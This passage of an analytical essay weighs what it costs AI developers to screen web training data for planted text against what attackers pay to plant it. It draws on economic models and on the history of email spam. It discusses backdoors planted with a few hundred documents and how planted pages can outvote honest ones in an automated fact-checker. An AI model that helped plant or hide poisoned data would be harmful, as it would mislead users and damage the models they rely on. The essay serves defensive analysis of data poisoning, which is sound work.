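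Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the best corpus size grows with the square root of computing power, or about 2.2-fold a year. If the cost of screening a document falls only as fast as hardware improves, the annual screening bill grows by:

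**2.2 / 1.49 ≈ 1.5**

Screening would therefore become a smaller share of the training budget each year. A screen that costs 1.6% of a training run now would cost about 0.1% in three years.

The web may not supply that much more good text. As machine-written pages spread, a developer may have to scan more pages to find each good one. L would also no longer be close to zero without a surplus of cleaned documents like Dolma 3's.

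A larger corpus makes an attack more expensive only if the attack depends on planted text making up a fixed share of the corpus. An attacker who needs 0.01% of the tokens has to post 2.2 times as many comments each year, while one who needs 250 documents pays the same as before. Hu and colleagues' backdoor experiments suggest that larger models may also learn more from each planted document.

Developers have a timing advantage over attackers. They can screen a page published in 2026 with the tools of 2028, at 2028 prices, and can recheck their old text whenever a better tool comes out. An attacker has to guess what those tools will be and can't change a copy that a crawler has already archived.

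### If checking depends on human time

In an economic model of AI by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because people have limited time and may have to wait a long while to see whether something worked. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for work that is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify.

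Screening would be in that zone if people had to check every page, but software does nearly all of it, at a small fraction of what human annotators cost. The remaining human work doesn't have to grow with the corpus. To measure how often an automated checker is wrong, a developer could pay people to review a random sample of 1,000 verdicts. At $7.50 each, that would cost $7,500 whether the corpus had a billion documents or a trillion. If the checker were right about 80% of the time, the developer could estimate its accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points.

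Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. This could easily happen in screening, because a checking model trained on last year's web may already have learned the planted claim it is supposed to catch. The random sample would probably miss the problem, because planted claims are rare and the sample measures accuracy on ordinary ones.

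Their model also explains why a developer might spend too little even on screening it can afford. Companies that deploy unverified systems keep the savings, while other people bear much of the risk. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a minor official, the answer harms the official and the user, but the developer may never hear about it.

### If AI mainly makes bad text cheaper

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, assume that AI easily replaces human labour in low-quality writing but mostly assists it in high-quality writing. They express this through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers switch from one input to another when relative prices change:

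**σ for low-quality text > 1 > σ for high-quality text**

The model implies that cheaper AI cuts the cost of bad text more than that of good text. A small cut in the price of AI lowers a producer's costs in proportion to AI's share of them. If AI accounts for 80% of the cost of a junk article and 10% of the cost of a carefully reported one, a 1% fall in its price makes the junk article 0.8% cheaper and the reported one 0.1% cheaper. In the model, pollution then rises and society ends up worse off, even though the technology has improved.

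The assumption about σ guarantees this result only once AI is cheap enough relative to labour. At higher prices, AI could make up a larger part of the cost of good text. AI is probably cheap enough now, since a 1,000-token article can cost less than a tenth of a cent to generate, while reporting still takes days. But Zhang and Zhang assume the two elasticities rather than estimating them. They also treat good text as requiring expertise and careful verification, which leaves out pages like a roofer's accurate list of services, where AI can do nearly all the writing.

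The model fits social media better than training data. In it, a single platform earns advertising revenue from whatever people look at, so it may profit from promoting junk. A corpus builder earns nothing from a bad page and has good reason to drop it if the filter can recognise it. More junk on the web also doesn't necessarily mean a larger share of junk in the corpus. State-controlled outlets, for example, supplied a smaller share of English FineWeb pages in 2025 than in early 2017.

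A filter that used to be adequate can still fail as the share of bad text rises. In *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a model produces candidate discoveries, a verifier accepts some, and the model trains on those. As new discoveries become rarer, a verifier that wrongly accepts a fixed fraction of bad candidates eventually lets in more errors than discoveries.

Suppose a filter keeps 99% of accurate web pages and 10% of false ones. If 1% of the pages on a subject are false, about 0.1% of those that pass the filter are false. If half are false, about 9% of those that pass are false, and the filter would have to keep only one false page in 1,000 to bring that share back to 0.1%. A developer therefore needs the best filters for the subjects that attackers flood, even if false text remains rare on the web as a whole.

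### A race between writing and reading

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, studies readers who must decide whether to ignore, check or trust each scientific paper. They know the author's reputation ρ, the probability that the paper is correct. A correct result is worth V to them, a wrong one that they use does damage D, and a check costs c. They check a paper when:

**c/V ≤ ρ < 1 − c/D**

Readers check a paper only when its author's reputation falls within a middle range. Below this range they ignore the paper, and above it they trust the author. If the value of a true paper (V) is 1, the damage from trusting a false one (D) is 2, and a check costs 0.2, readers check authors with reputations from 0.2 to 0.9. If the cost of a check rises to 0.5, they check only those from 0.5 to 0.75. If it rises above two thirds, they check nobody and rely on reputation alone.

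The cost of a check rises when writing becomes cheaper, because more papers compete for the same attention. Kuhle shows that the outcome depends on a single ratio:

**total attention × cost of writing / attention needed per check**

If readers' total attention is fixed, they check a wider range of authors only when the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Either could fall faster, so verification need not fall behind.

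A developer's total attention, though, is a computing budget, which can grow. Suppose screening budgets rise 3.5-fold a year along with training costs, and models become ten times cheaper. At VEX-Bench's search price, a check then costs about two thirds as much as before. The ratio is multiplied by 3.5 × 0.1 / 0.68, or about 0.5, so the developer can check a smaller part of what people write. If a search costs 0.3 cents, the ratio roughly triples.

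The only attacker cost in these calculations is the cost of writing. Cheaper text makes almost no difference to someone who pays 10 cents to post a comment, so the developer's position improves even if searching stays expensive. Cheaper writing is more helpful to someone who owns a large website, because they pay little to publish each page, but the developer can remove the whole site with a single blocklist entry.

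Cunningham expects reputation to matter less if models make quality easy to observe directly, while Kuhle expects it to matter more if writing gets easier before quality gets easier to observe. Cunningham's prediction seems more likely for claims that a model can check against a reliable page. But a developer assessing an anonymous blog's report of a chemical spill may have little to go on besides the author's record.

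Kuhle also considers readers who let an AI summarise the literature by majority vote. If careful papers are right with probability q and all the others copy one wrong answer, the summary is wrong once the copies exceed this share:

**1 − 1/(2q)**

Planted pages can outvote honest ones in an automated fact-checker that counts how many sites support each of two possible answers. If ten honest pages discuss a small company and eight of them are right, six planted pages supporting the wrong answer are enough to tie the vote. At that rate of accuracy, the vote ties whenever planted pages make up 37.5% of the total. An attacker would need thousands of pages to do the same for a well-known fact, because many more honest pages discuss it. For an obscure subject, an attacker may therefore need fewer pages to mislead the checker than to change the model.

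### The precedent of email spam

Email providers have faced a similar imbalance for decades, and email has remained usable even though sending spam costs almost nothing. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a Conversable Economist blog post about a journal article of the same name, put the volume at about 100 billion spam messages a day. Providers blocked the overwhelming majority before they reached even the junk folder.

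*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The losses were about 100 times the revenue, an imbalance that evidently did not defeat the defenders, and they would have been much higher if companies had not invested in filtering.

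Filtering spam was still expensive. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012), quoting the article, reports that mail systems needed more than five times the server capacity they would have needed without spam. People also lost time to the junk that got through and missed important messages that filters wrongly rejected.

Large email providers had an advantage against spam because they could spot a campaign across many inboxes and use what they learned to protect every customer. Reiley and Rao note in an earlier version of *The Economics of Spam* that these economies of scale helped concentrate email in the hands of a few companies. Screening training data may have a similar effect. A laboratory can spread the cost of a filter over a $42 million training run, while a small developer has to rely on filters and corpora that others publish.

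Spammers also had very little money per message. At 100 billion messages a day, $200 million a year comes to about half a thousandth of a cent each. A filter that cut the delivery rate from 10% to 1% forced a spammer to send ten times as many messages for the same sales. A few senders accounted for much of the spam. When one large spammer was shut down in 2009, global email traffic fell by a third.

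Higher costs are less likely to stop a government that plants propaganda than a spammer, because the government doesn't need to make a profit. It may also need far fewer successes, since a spammer has to reach millions of people to find a few buyers, while a few hundred documents were enough to plant the simplest backdoor.

The biggest difference between filtering spam and screening training data is how soon the defender learns of a mistake. Email users recognise spam at once and can report it with a click, which gives the provider a steady supply of labelled examples. A planted page may not affect a model's answers until a year after publication. Even then, a user who reads a wrong opening date for a bridge has no reason to suspect it, and a developer who hears about the error still has to find the pages behind it. Attackers also get slow feedback, which makes it harder for them to improve,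 but developers can't count on noticing the attacks they need to learn from.

Mistakes also cost more to repair than in spam filtering, where a missed message can be deleted in a second. If a planted backdoor forced a developer to retrain the $42 million model, the $650,000 screen would pay for itself by lowering the chance of retraining by 1.6 percentage points. Further training or a filter on the model's answers would often be cheaper than retraining, and the screen would then have to reduce the risk by more to be worth its price.

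A corpus builder can usually reject some good text by mistake without much harm, so it can screen more strictly than an email provider. The provider has to let doubtful messages through because discarding a real job offer would fail its customer.

Defending a chatbot that looks up web pages when it answers is much more like filtering email, because users can report a false page and the operator can block the site the same afternoon.
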